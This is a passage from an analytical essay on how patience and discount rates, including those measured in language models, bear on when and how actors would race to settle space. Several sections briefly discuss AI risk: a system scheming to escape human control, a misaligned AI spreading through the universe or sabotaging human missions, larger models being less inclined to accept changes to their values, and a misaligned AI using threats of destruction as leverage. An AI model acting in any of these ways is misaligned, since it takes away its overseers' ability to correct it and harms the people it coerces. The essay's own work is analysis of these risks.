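| Score | k per day | Delay that halves the value |
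|---|---|---|
| Lowest the questionnaire can record | 0.00016 | 17 years |
| Most patient model in Ozer and Nti (median) | 0.0003 | 9 years |
| Upper limit for the models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 0.005 | 200 days |
| Least patient model in Ozer and Nti (median) | 0.006 | 167 days |
| People in Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 0.013 | 77 days |

These models are patient only in comparison with people who answer questionnaires. A k of 0.0003 per day is 11% a year, and an actor that discounted exponentially at that rate would place almost no value on distant stars. The questionnaire also could not have detected a truly patient model, because its most demanding choice, between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, only separates rates above and below about 6% a year. A model with no time preference and one that discounts at 5% a year would both wait every time and get the same score.

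The scores also depended on how the question was asked. A sentence about being under pressure raised k 2.8-fold when Ozer and Nti included it at the start of a new conversation, and 12.6-fold when they added it in a follow-up after the model had already answered. They suggest that a model takes the repeated question as a request for a different answer. In an earlier pilot, a Qwen model chose the later reward all 27 times and explained that an AI has no financial needs or time preference of its own. After the follow-up, it chose the immediate reward 21 times. A more basic test of consistency is whether a model waits more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no such pattern in most of the models it tested.

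Imitation could account for much of the rest. People discount money roughly hyperbolically, and a model trained on what they write about money may reproduce the curve without preferring anything. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) mentions work by Yan and colleagues in which models put much the same value on travel time as people do. Language models don't travel, so they presumably learned those values from us. They also have no use for $1,000 and experience no wait before a date 60 months away. *Why wait?* points out that even in people, measured discount rates are a poor guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how a model would value galaxies over a billion years from how it values dollars over five.

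### Finishing long tasks is not the same as caring about the future

AI systems' growing ability to complete long projects is weak evidence that they are patient. A system might spend three weeks building a database because a user asked for one, yet not care what happens to it the day after it is finished. Another might care a great deal about the year 10,000 but plan too badly to influence it. *Why wait?* treats a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) as a way to reduce discounting, but a model that can consider more of the past and future doesn't necessarily care more about either.

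An experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues shows that an observer who saw only a model's choices could easily mistake a failure to apply a deadline for patience. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

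One remedy is to estimate separately how much weight an agent gives to later consequences and whether it considers them at all. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a parameter for each. Without the second parameter, an agent that looks one step ahead on some decisions and many steps ahead on others would appear to have a strange discount rate.

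A long campaign of settlement requires both ability and concern for the outcome, but no single agent needs to have both. A patient person could supply the aim, and a capable but indifferent AI system could supply the engineering.

### Whose patience a delegated system applies

When an AI system acts for someone, the discount rate it uses could come from explicit instructions, a guess about what that person wants, or the model's own default, and these can differ widely. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), in which AI agents bargain as buyer and seller, distinguishes between an agent's patience across rounds of offers and the rate at which its principal (the person or firm it represents) discounts real time.

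The distinction can cost the principal a lot of money. Suppose each round takes one second and the principal discounts at 5% a year. A delay of a hundred rounds then costs the principal less than a millionth of the deal's value. But if the agent's prompt sets a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the agent treats a deal ten rounds away as worth 35% of one now, and it will concede far too much. In the standard model of alternating offers, a seller with a factor of 0.9 facing a buyer with 0.99 gets about 8% of the gains if the buyer makes the first offer. If both had factors of 0.99, the seller would get almost half.

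No principal can give instructions for every decision in advance, so an AI system must sometimes rely on its own preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments without saying how cautious to be. Every model was risk-averse, but by different amounts, so models from different companies chose different portfolios from the same options. The researchers then used fine-tuning, or further training, to give an open model a risk attitude they had set in advance. Nobody has shown the same for patience over centuries, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it ran and more than tripled the odds that it would favour a long-term answer.

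If default time preferences work like default risk preferences, thousands of firms that use the same model could end up with similar patience without having chosen it. A model's patience can also depend on the role or situation it is given. In the experiment by Mazyaki and colleagues, the two models that responded properly to instructions became more patient when they acted as a finance minister and less patient when they imagined a national disaster. A government that relied on such a system in a crisis might get shorter-sighted advice while deciding what to do with the Solar System.

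Principals' discount rates can also change. Someone who wants resources only for personal use might have a pure time preference of 1% a year and a 1.3% yearly chance of death, which together give an effective discount rate of 2.3%. If medicine cut the yearly chance of death to 0.05%, the rate would fall to 1.05%, and a growing sphere of stars would be worth about ten times as much to that person. For someone with no pure time preference, the same advance would multiply the value by more than 17,000. Longer lives would therefore increase the value most for people who were already patient, provided they still had a use for more stars.

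Institutions can outlast any natural human lifespan, but their aims may drift as new people take over. If an institution has a 0.1% chance each year of abandoning its founding purpose, that purpose has an even chance of lasting about 700 years and almost none of lasting 10,000. Even if the annual chance were one in a million, the purpose would have at best an 8% chance of lasting until a probe could reach Andromeda, so only extraordinarily stable institutions could act on a concern for other galaxies.

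AI systems might provide that stability. A founder could leave instructions to many identical copies that check one another for errors. The arrangement would resemble a trust that carries out a dead person's wishes, but without trustees who could change their minds. This lock-in could bind a founder who discounts hyperbolically and would otherwise cancel the voyage just before departure. But it would preserve impatience equally well. If a company tells its AI system to maximise profits at a 7% discount rate and nobody can alter the instruction, the system may go on ignoring distant stars long after every shareholder has died.

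### Building short-sighted AI

Developers could try to build AI systems that give no weight to outcomes after a certain point. A system that cared only about the next week would have no use for another star. It would also gain little from a slow plan to escape human control, which is why Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguish the risks of a short-sighted system from those of one that can scheme over long horizons. People could still use such systems for long projects by dividing the work into short tasks and controlling the overall plan themselves.

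Short-sightedness can make a system more dangerous nearby. If it ignores everything after this week, the prospect of punishment, pollution or a ruined trading relationship next year won't deter it. It would also have no reason of its own to avoid building a patient successor if that helped with today's task. Many of the most useful jobs, such as maintaining a dam or designing a vaccine programme, require somebody to care about later decades, so competition could push developers towards systems that do.

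It also matters whether the cut-off moves forward with time or stays at a fixed date. Suppose a system always looks 20 years ahead. At half the speed of light, a probe reaches the nearest star in about eight and a half years, so the system could have reason to settle it, and then to settle the next one from there. It might eventually cross the galaxy without ever having cared about anything more than 20 years ahead. At a tenth of the speed of light, the first trip takes 42 years, so the expansion never starts. A fixed calendar date would rule out this step-by-step spread, but it leaves open what the system would do after that date.

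It would also be hard to check that a system was short-sighted. Its behavior in short training episodes can't show whether its goal ends with the episode or continues, and a single sentence can change its answers to the questionnaires. A developer might do better to limit what a system can do over long periods than to rely on its apparent preferences. For example, the developer could end the system's access to machines and money at regular intervals.

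### Building AI that is averse to settling space

Another proposal targets expansion rather than patience. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a post on the LessWrong and Effective Altruism forums, suggests giving early AI systems an active desire not to colonize space. People could remove this desire once the systems reliably accepted correction. The post presents this as a "Plan B" that would make a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with ours, less likely to spread through the universe.

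The case rests largely on two hypotheses about aliens. The first is that other civilisations will claim most of the resources within our reach whether or not we expand. The second is that they would, on average, use each unit of those resources about as well as our own descendants would. If both are right, little is lost when a failed AI project doesn't expand into space, because others will use the stars instead. The post doesn't claim to establish either hypothesis, and it quotes Toby Ord's view that we are probably alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If he is right, the stars would stay empty for as long as the aversion lasted. That might still be better than handing them to a misaligned system, especially if people survived and could settle them later.

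Unlike a short-sighted system, one with an aversion to settling space can still care about long-term projects such as a dam or a vaccine programme. But a system that disliked all colonization, whoever did it, might sabotage human missions, so the aversion should cover only what the system itself does or helps to do. Developers would also need a way to remove the aversion, which might be hard if it were strong enough to hold back a misaligned system. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models were less inclined to accept major changes to their future values, though they found no sign that current models actively resist such changes.

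An aversion to leaving the Solar System also might not prevent conflict. A system that wants ever more resources but won't leave can get them only within the Solar System. If several such systems served rival owners, they might fight harder over asteroids and sunlight than systems that were free to go elsewhere.

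## When a patient actor would launch

A patient actor values distant stars more than an impatient one does, but it loses a smaller share of their value by waiting. If an actor that discounts exponentially at an annual rate δ postpones its whole expansion by D years, it reaches every star D years later, and the total value is multiplied by e^(−δD). A delay of 100 years therefore reduces the total value by 63% at a discount rate of 1% a year, but by only 0.01% at a rate of one in a million a year.

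The table applies this to the growing sphere of stars, assuming probes travel at 10% of the speed of light. The bottom row instead counts only the Andromeda galaxy and assumes almost the speed of light. The last column gives the longest delay an actor would accept if waiting made the expansion 1% more valuable.

| Discount rate per year | Value at stake, in stars held today | Loss from a 100-year delay | Delay worth a 1% gain |
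|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 4 | 95%, or 3.5 stars | 4 months |
| 1% | about 100 | 63%, or 63 stars | 1 year |
| 0.1% | about 100,000 | 9.5%, or 9,500 stars | 10 years |
| One in a million | 82 billion | 0.01%, or 8 million stars | 10,000 years |

A patient actor loses far more stars by waiting than an impatient one does, but those stars are a tiny share of what it stands to gain. It could spend 10,000 years developing safer probes, or working out what it wants from the stars, and break even if the result were 1% better. A patient actor that hurries must therefore have a reason other than patience.

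### Galaxies moving out of reach

Because space is expanding, even an actor with no time preference has some reason to hurry. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, but billions remain, so Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. An actor that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. Waiting 100 million years would lose about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These shares are nearly the same for any probe speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

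In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste". A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or what people achieved in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. Increasing the probes' speed by one part in 15 billion would also be enough, because the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of that speed.

The deadline also applies only to galaxies beyond our small cluster, the Local Group. Gravity holds its 55 or so galaxies together, so they will still be reachable in 150 billion years, when all other galaxies will be out of reach. An actor that wants only the Milky Way and Andromeda can ignore cosmic expansion.

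### Growth at home

An actor can also get richer while it waits. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out when a settlement should stop growing and turn its capital into probes. The settlement starts with a little capital, which grows at a yearly rate g. Growth slows as the settlement uses up its best resources, such as asteroids with both useful ores and plenty of sunlight. The value of a probe falls by a share λ for each year its launch is delayed.

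If the settlement waits one more year, it can build about 1 + g times as many probes, each worth about 1 − λ times as much. Waiting is better as long as g is greater than λ. The settlement should keep all its capital at home until its growth rate g falls to λ, then send it out. Hanson finds that almost all the probes leave at the same time if growth falls as resources run out while λ changes only slowly.

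For an actor without rivals, λ is its discount rate plus the one part in 5 billion that it loses to cosmic expansion. If growth at home is falling, a lower discount rate means a later launch, because growth takes longer to fall to λ.

The table gives launch dates in two imaginary economies. In the slow one, growth starts at 10% a year and halves every century. The fast one begins with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and doubles its capital every year at first. The Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts in total, by Ord's figures, so the fast economy would need about 31 doublings to use all of it. That economy's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the Sun's output it already uses.

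| λ per year | Launch in the slow economy | Launch in the fast economy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | year 100 | year 35 |
| 1% | year 330 | year 37 |
| 0.1% | year 660 | year 40 |
| One in a million | year 1,660 | year 50 |
| One in 5 billion (no time preference) | year 2,890 | year 63 |

In the fast economy, an actor with almost any ordinary discount rate keeps its capital at home for the first three decades, because capital there doubles every year and no other use can match that. Growth then collapses so quickly that a very patient actor launches only 15 years after one with a 5% rate. In the slow economy the gap is more than 1,500 years, but capital grows by only about 15% in the last thousand years of waiting (years 660 to 1,660), so even a modest danger at home would justify launching sooner.

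Hanson's rule assumes that twice as many probes are worth twice as much. That is doubtful for machines that copy themselves, since the first probe to reach a galaxy could matter far more than the millionth. The rule is therefore a guide for most of an actor's capital, but the actor could still launch a few cheap probes early. If an actor in the fast economy diverted a millionth of its capital to a mission, roughly the share implied by Shulman's energy estimate on Reflective Disequilibrium, it would delay its growth by about 45 seconds.

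The benefit of launching early is small too. For an actor with an annual discount rate of one in a million, a 50-year head start adds 0.005% to the value of the expansion. A slightly higher chance of a design error would outweigh that, especially as it might be impossible to recall a faulty probe once it had started copying itself.

### Colonists who wait for growth to slow

Hanson finds that colonists who compete to stay ahead of everyone else also wait. At the leading edge of an expansion, the winners are those with the highest average speed, including time spent at stops. If a probe faces the same chance of destruction in every light year, leading-edge colonists don't launch until growth at their current stop has started to slow.

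Suppose a colony doubles its capital every year and a probe costs about 1,000 times the colony's starting capital. Probes travel at almost the speed of light, and half of those remaining are lost every ten light years.

- After 11 years the colony can afford two probes, and can expect one to survive for ten light years. It advances ten light years in 21 years, an average of 48% of the speed of light.
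- After 20 years it can afford about 1,000 probes, and can expect one to survive for 100 light years. Its average speed is 83% of the speed of light.
- After 40 years it can afford about a billion, and can expect one to survive for 300 light years. Its average speed is 88% of the speed of light.

As long as the doublings continue, a longer stop makes the colonists faster overall.

Another of Hanson's results covers colonists who have fallen behind the leading edge. If the expansion has settled into a wave that keeps its shape as it moves, and free stars become harder to find over time, these colonists also launch only when local growth is slowing. This holds even if the chance of destruction varies.

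Both results assume that the first to arrive at a star gets it, that technology no longer improves, and that colonists are neutral about risk. Hanson concludes that if the first colonists from our Solar System behave roughly like those in the model, they won't leave "in earnest" until growth here begins to slow. He leaves risk aversion and technological change at the starting point for further study. The gap on technological change is important because the first launches might well happen when technology is changing very rapidly.

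### Faster craft later

If technology is still improving, a craft that leaves later may overtake one that left earlier. Voyagers may keep putting off a journey because they expect a faster craft to pass them and colonize the destination first. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap.

Kennedy's "wait calculation" shows that voyagers should leave at a definite date, when one more year of waiting would shorten the journey by only one year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his example of a trip of six light years, roughly the distance to Barnard's Star, in an economy that grows by 1.4% a year. The best departure is about 635 years from now, and the journey then takes 145 years. Kennedy (2013) stresses in *The Wait Calculation* that anyone who leaves before or after that date arrives later.

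If speed grows at a constant rate r, a craft that leaves on the best departure date takes 1/r years to arrive. At a rate of 0.7% a year, the journey takes 143 years, which is close to Kennedy's figure. Speed would grow at that rate if the energy for each mission grew as fast as an economy growing at 1.4% a year, because the energy of a moving craft rises with the square of its speed.

If the mission costs little, the best departure date is the same for patient and impatient actors, since both want to arrive as early as possible. Their discount rates determine whether they would pay for the voyage. A benefit 780 years away keeps 46% of its value at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, but only 0.04% at a rate of 1%.

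Faster progress brings the departure date closer. If speeds grew by 7% a year from the same starting point, voyagers should leave in about a century, and the journey would take 14 years. But Kennedy advises against waiting for a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, he argues that overall growth is the sum of progress in many fields, so a discovery in one field probably won't change it suddenly. That seems reasonable for an economy like today's, but less so if AI systems could speed up research in every field at once.

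The speed of light limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) extends the calculation to very fast craft. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) reports Heller's conclusion that above a certain speed, later improvements no longer justify waiting. For example, if a craft could reach Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away, in 20 years, a craft that left 16 years after it would arrive later even at the speed of light.

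For distant galaxies, small improvements in speed justify much longer waits. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light would bring its arrival at Andromeda forward by about 23,000 years. An actor that cared only about reaching Andromeda early should be willing to wait almost that long for the faster probe. Overtaking may matter less for nearer destinations, because a slow probe could receive new designs by radio when it arrived and build faster successors there.

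### Claiming early and consuming late

An actor can claim a star now and use it later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations might expand early, secure their resources and then wait for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season, and offer it as a possible reason we see no aliens.

The argument rests on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. Computers have to erase bits to correct errors, even if they do everything else reversibly. The coldest place to send the heat will eventually be the background radiation that fills space. Its temperature is now about 3 kelvin and will fall to a final level of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. One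 joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today, and the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation than the energy in the observable universe could now.

Stars would keep burning while a civilisation lay dormant, but fusion turns less than 0.1% of a typical star's mass into radiation over its lifetime. A civilisation that could convert matter into energy would therefore lose little by leaving the stars alone. Intruders would be a greater danger, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a dormant civilisation would leave automatic systems on guard, perhaps to stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes.

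Very few actors would be patient enough to wait. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is a growth rate of about one part in 20 billion a year. An actor that discounts at one part in a million a year would do better to use its energy immediately. Even an actor that paused its clock while it waited would need to keep the yearly chance of losing its resources below about one in 20 billion.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait even then. The resource a computer uses up is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered state. One bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. A civilisation with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine between them until both reach the same temperature, using the work to erase bits and putting the disorder into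 the cold object. This sends nothing into the background radiation, so the civilisation loses nothing by doing it now.

On this view, waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference within it. Until then, even matter with no such differences left would be useful, because the civilisation could build containers from it, trap some of the background radiation inside and use that as a fresh supply. Bennett and colleagues warn that both sides rely on a simplified model of the radiation that might not hold in the real universe. Their objection still seems strong today, when every star is far hotter than the space around it.

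The dispute makes little difference to the launch date. Sandberg and colleagues want a civilisation to gather its resources before it sleeps, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of space is an extra reason to control as much matter as possible. But planning to use resources late could weaken the motive to travel far for them. If Sandberg and colleagues are right about how much waiting gains, a civilisation with a single supercluster of galaxies could achieve far more by waiting than by settling the rest of the accessible universe and using it early. A satiable actor might then stay near home, though a resource-hungry one would still want all the resources it could reach.

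### What a rival changes

A possible rival can make a patient actor hurry. If there is a yearly chance h that somebody else claims the stars first, the value of a later launch falls at a rate of δ + h instead of the discount rate δ alone. In the slow economy, a patient actor with a discount rate of one in a million would launch in year 1,660 without a rival, but in year 330 with a 1% yearly chance of losing to one. For an actor that discounts at 5%, the same risk only moves the launch from year 100 to year 74. The patient actor reacts far more strongly because it has little other reason to hurry.

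Threats to an actor's capital at home can have a similar effect. Shulman notes that even the most patient investor must allow for a 2% yearly wealth tax, and that wars and revolutions can also destroy investments. Such losses reduce the return on staying, so growth at home falls to the launch threshold sooner. A risk that somebody will seize a colony after it has settled makes the colony less valuable, but if the risk is the same whenever the probe leaves, launching earlier would not avoid it.

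If the first arrival can hold a galaxy, an actor might remove much of the danger of waiting by sending a few probes early to claim galaxies while most of its capital kept growing at home. A rival could do the same for very little money. Each would then have reason to launch before the other, and might spend more on faster probes.

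## Racing between patient rivals

Fear of a rival can make a patient actor launch earlier than it otherwise would. It can also make the actor spend more, since extra resources might decide who reaches a star first. How much it spends depends on what the star is worth today to each side, which depends on how patient each side is.

### A contest for a distant star

Economists often model this kind of competition with a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V₁ today to one side and V₂ to the other, and they spend x₁ and x₂, the side that spends x₁ can expect to gain

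V₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

It should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit of expected value, which happens when V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. The same reasoning gives V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 for its rival. Solving the two equations together gives

x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and x₂ = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)²

Each side therefore spends in proportion to what the prize is worth to it. If both value the prize equally, each spends a quarter of that value. Dissipation, the share of the prize's value that rivals use up competing for it, is then one half.

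An actor with a 3% discount rate values a prize 100 years away at e^(−3), or about 5%, of its undiscounted value, while an actor with no time preference values it in full. The table gives the results as shares of the undiscounted value.

| Rivals | Each side spends | Total spent | Chance of winning | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 3% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 50% each | 1.2% each |
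| One patient, one at 3% | 4.5% (patient) and 0.2% | 4.7% | 95% (patient) and 5% | 91% (patient) and 0.01% |
| Both patient | 25% | 50% | 50% each | 25% each |

If only one actor is patient, it wins almost every time and spends little, because its rival barely tries. Actors spend heavily only when at least two of them are patient and resource-hungry. A patient but satiable actor that already has enough stars would also hardly compete.

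Together, the two impatient rivals still use up half of what the prize is worth to them. They waste less than patient rivals only because a distant prize is worth so little to them now. If the prize were ten years away, each would spend 18.5% of the prize's full value, not far below the 25% that patient rivals spend. Patience therefore affects spending much more in a race for distant stars than in a race for asteroids.

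A patient actor does worse as its rival becomes more patient. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, shows that when the prize becomes more valuable to the weaker side, both sides spend more. If the impatient rival in the table lowered its discount rate from 3% to 1%, total spending would rise from 4.7% to 27% of the prize's value, and the patient actor's expected gain would fall from 91% to 53%. Longer lives or more stable institutions could make a rival more patient.

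More rivals also mean more waste. Ten patient rivals would together spend 90% of the prize's value. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) proves that an extra player raises dissipation even when the players value the prize differently. But when two patient actors are already spending half of the prize's value, a third gains by joining only if the prize, after discounting, is worth more than half of its full value to that actor. For a prize 100 years away, the third actor's discount rate would have to be below about 0.7% a year.

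All these figures assume that an actor doubles its odds by doubling its spending. A more general formula raises each side's spending to some power before calculating the shares. Two equal rivals then together use up half the prize's value multiplied by that power, so they waste all of it at a power of 2 but only 5% at a power of 0.1. The economist Hirshleifer points out that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' spending rather than the ratio. In that case, if a small lead in spending barely changed the outcome, both sides might do best to spend nothing. How much the rivals waste therefore depends on how much an actor can improve its chances by using more energy and matter.

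### What extra spending buys

An actor can make its probes faster, make them heavier or send more of them. Near the speed of light, even a small increase in speed takes a lot of energy. A probe of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). As v approaches c, γ grows without limit. A probe that must stop at its destination also has to carry fuel for braking, and the launch has to accelerate that fuel too.

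The table combines both requirements for a journey of 100 light years. It gives the launch energy as a multiple of the payload's rest energy, the energy that converting its entire mass would release. It assumes an ideal braking engine that turns matter entirely into light.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrival after a light signal | Launch energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 years | 0.27 |
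| 90% | 11 years | 5.6 |
| 99% | 1 year | 86 |
| 99.9% | 5 weeks | 960 |
| 99.99% | 4 days | 9,900 |

Near light speed, halving the probe's delay behind a light signal roughly doubles the energy needed. Raising the speed from 99% to 99.99% of light speed takes about 115 times as much energy and brings the arrival forward by only a year. Less efficient engines need far more energy to reach high speeds. By a formula in *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a fusion rocket that had to stop one kilogram of payload from 90% of light speed would weigh about 240,000 kilograms at launch. A probe could avoid most of that mass by braking with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas between the stars.

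Extra mass also helps a probe survive larger grains of dust. Sandberg calculates that gas would heat a cube one metre across to the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2, or about 99.7% of light speed. A long, thin probe could go faster.

Sending more probes guards against losses on the way, but it leaves less energy to launch each one. If an actor can convert matter perfectly into energy and turns a share f of its mass into probes, using the rest to launch them, the probes reach a speed of c√(1 − f²). They travel at 87% of light speed if half the mass becomes probes, and at 99.5% if a tenth does, but the faster fleet has only a fifth as many probes.

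These energy requirements rise steeply, but from a low base. Sending a 500-tonne payload at 99% of light speed would take as much energy as the Sun emits in a hundredth of a second.

### A race between two groups

Sandberg asks what would happen if two groups with advanced technology left the same place at the same time, each trying to claim as much of the universe as possible. He assumes that nobody can profitably take a claimed system, because the holder could destroy its resources before an invader got them.

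In the simplest case, the group with more resources wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and uses its extra resources to make them slightly faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few good targets and send faster probes there. But if the richer group saw this, it could do the same and still arrive first, though it would have to leave some other targets until later. The poorer group therefore has a chance only if it can surprise its rival, for example by launching early and in secret or by choosing its targets at random.

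In a Tullock contest, by contrast, a side with 40% of the spending wins 40% of the time. If instead the richer group is sure to win and both groups can see each other's resources, the poorer one has no reason to launch, and the race might waste very little. Secrecy could therefore make a race more wasteful.

The Tullock formula fits better once both groups reach a practical speed limit, because neither can then be sure of arriving first and the winner depends on accidents along the way. If every probe has the same chance of being first, a group's chance of winning is its share of the probes. Sandberg compares such probes to lottery tickets and notes that groups might launch even probes that will probably fail. The richer group could use its surplus to settle safe targets and leave its rival to gamble on risky ones.

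He also considers a group that collects resources nearby before it heads for a distant target. In his example, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and goes straight to a destination 200 light years away. At 83% of light speed, it arrives in 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It can win only if it spends between seven and 40 years collecting.

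The example depends on how quickly a group can put a new star's resources to use. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years. If the poorer group had to wait that long after collecting, it would arrive in year 254 and lose. Over millions of light years, 40 years would hardly matter. But the richer group could use the same strategy, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major mistake. Patient actors that want distant galaxies would therefore also compete for the nearest resources, contrary to the idea that only impatient actors do.

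Alien rivals would change which regions are the best targets. If alien civilisations also expand, they will probably have claimed the most distant regions already. The nearest space will probably still be free, but it contains few resources. Sandberg finds that an actor that knew how common such civilisations were should concentrate on distances similar to the typical gap between them. Competition from them would remain a reason to hurry even if actors from Earth reached an agreement among themselves. However, if civilisations are rare enough, the expansion of space will keep them from ever meeting.

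### How much would a race waste?

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* doesn't estimate what share of the resources they settle competing colonists would lose. Its model is compatible with a loss of less than one millionth, although its title suggests they would use up most of them. In 2026, people interested in the long-term future were still arguing about whether the waste would be large.

The case for large waste is clearest with two rivals that each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. In a Tullock contest, each uses up a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns. Each keeps the other quarter and has an even chance of winning the new galaxy, for an average of three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy, each would have had the equivalent of a whole one. Even if extra speed soon stopped helping, they could keep adding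 probes and armed escorts.

One argument that racing would waste little is that an actor can send a huge number of very fast probes with a tiny share of its resources, and using more achieves little. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system, converted perfectly into energy and probes, could send more than five million kilograms of probes at about 96% of light speed to each of 10²² stars, roughly the number in the reachable universe. He concludes that the energy used for speed is very small compared with the resources within reach, although actors who gamble on sending more probes could use up any amount.

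The rivals' resources also limit how much they can waste. Two actors that share the Solar System can't spend a quarter of the value of Andromeda, because they don't have that much. If they used up the entire Solar System to reach a galaxy of a trillion stars, they would lose about a trillionth of the galaxy's value. The half-galaxy example applies only to later generations that already own resources on the same scale as their next target.

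Even those generations might be unable to spend their wealth quickly. Stars like the Sun radiate only a tiny fraction of their mass over lifetimes of about ten billion years, so a civilisation that spent all its starlight on a million-year race would use less than a ten-millionth of its stars' mass. The frontier would have moved on by the time settlers along the way had collected much more. Large waste becomes more plausible if settlers could convert matter into energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes, and if probes could travel only a limited distance per trip, so that every generation had new targets to fight over.

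The first race from the Solar System seems unlikely to waste more than a tiny share of the accessible universe. Later races might waste much more, but nobody has good evidence about how much. Even a tiny loss on that scale could be a disaster for people in the Solar System, who would need the same sunlight and matter that the racers wanted to use.

Actors might negotiate to avoid a destructive race, but the possibility of one can affect their agreement even if no race takes place. Some people expect such agreements to be easy because few actors would want resources only to expand further.

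Suppose actor A values its own victory at 3 and actor B's victory at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value ruin at 0. First A and then B gets one chance to start a reckless race, which gives the actor that starts it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither starts a race, each has an even chance of winning. B would race, since racing gives it 1.8 on average and waiting gives it 1.5. A can expect 1.8 from racing and 1.2 from waiting for B to race, but it gets 2 if it gives in. A therefore gives in and B takes everything. Neither wastes any resources, but the actor that cares less about the other's victory gains from its willingness to risk ruin.

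The game also shows a weakness in a common argument about AI. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a world in which a misaligned AI system controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. If people can use an equivalent of every strategy available to the AI system, one might expect them to end up with 99% of the universe. That reasoning works best when the two sides are only dividing a fixed total. If the AI system can credibly threaten to destroy part of the total and people care too much to copy the threat, they might end up with less than 99%. The first-mover race also weakens the argument, because a group with slightly more resources might take everything.

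### Does patience help rivals agree?

Patient rivals have the most to gain from a settlement. In the contest for a prize 100 years away, two patient actors can each expect 25% of its value after costs, but each gets 50% if they split the prize without racing. Two actors with a 3% discount rate would also double their gains, but only from 1.2% to 2.5% of the full value each. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) likewise contrast contests with bargaining, noting that the players' shares in a contest add up to less than one because some of the prize is lost in the contest.

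It is less clear how patient rivals would divide the prize. An actor that expects to win the whole race has little reason to accept half, however patient it is. Häfner and Nöldeke show that in contests between unequal players, any pair of shares that adds up to less than one can arise. Agreement is therefore easier when neither side knows who would win, so it might be best to negotiate before anyone has a clear lead in probe technology.

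If the rivals deal with each other repeatedly, patience also gives them a reason to keep their promises. Suppose each gains 3 units a round while both keep an agreement and 1 unit a round after it collapses. An actor that breaks the agreement gains 5 units in that round, but the agreement then collapses for good. Keeping the agreement is better if the actor values a benefit one round later more than half as much as the same benefit now.

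The length of a round is the time it takes to discover a violation and respond. An actor with a 3% discount rate would keep the agreement if a round lasted up to 23 years, one with a 0.1% rate if it lasted up to 693 years, and one with a 0.0001% rate if it lasted up to 693,000 years. News from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to arrive, so even the most patient of these actors would break an agreement with someone there.

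Experiments support the basic theory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round, chance decided whether the game continued. Players cheated much less when further rounds were more likely, and the effect was about as large as the theory predicted. But the players always knew what their partner had done in the last round, and cheating once didn't give them a permanent advantage, as it might in a race for galaxies.

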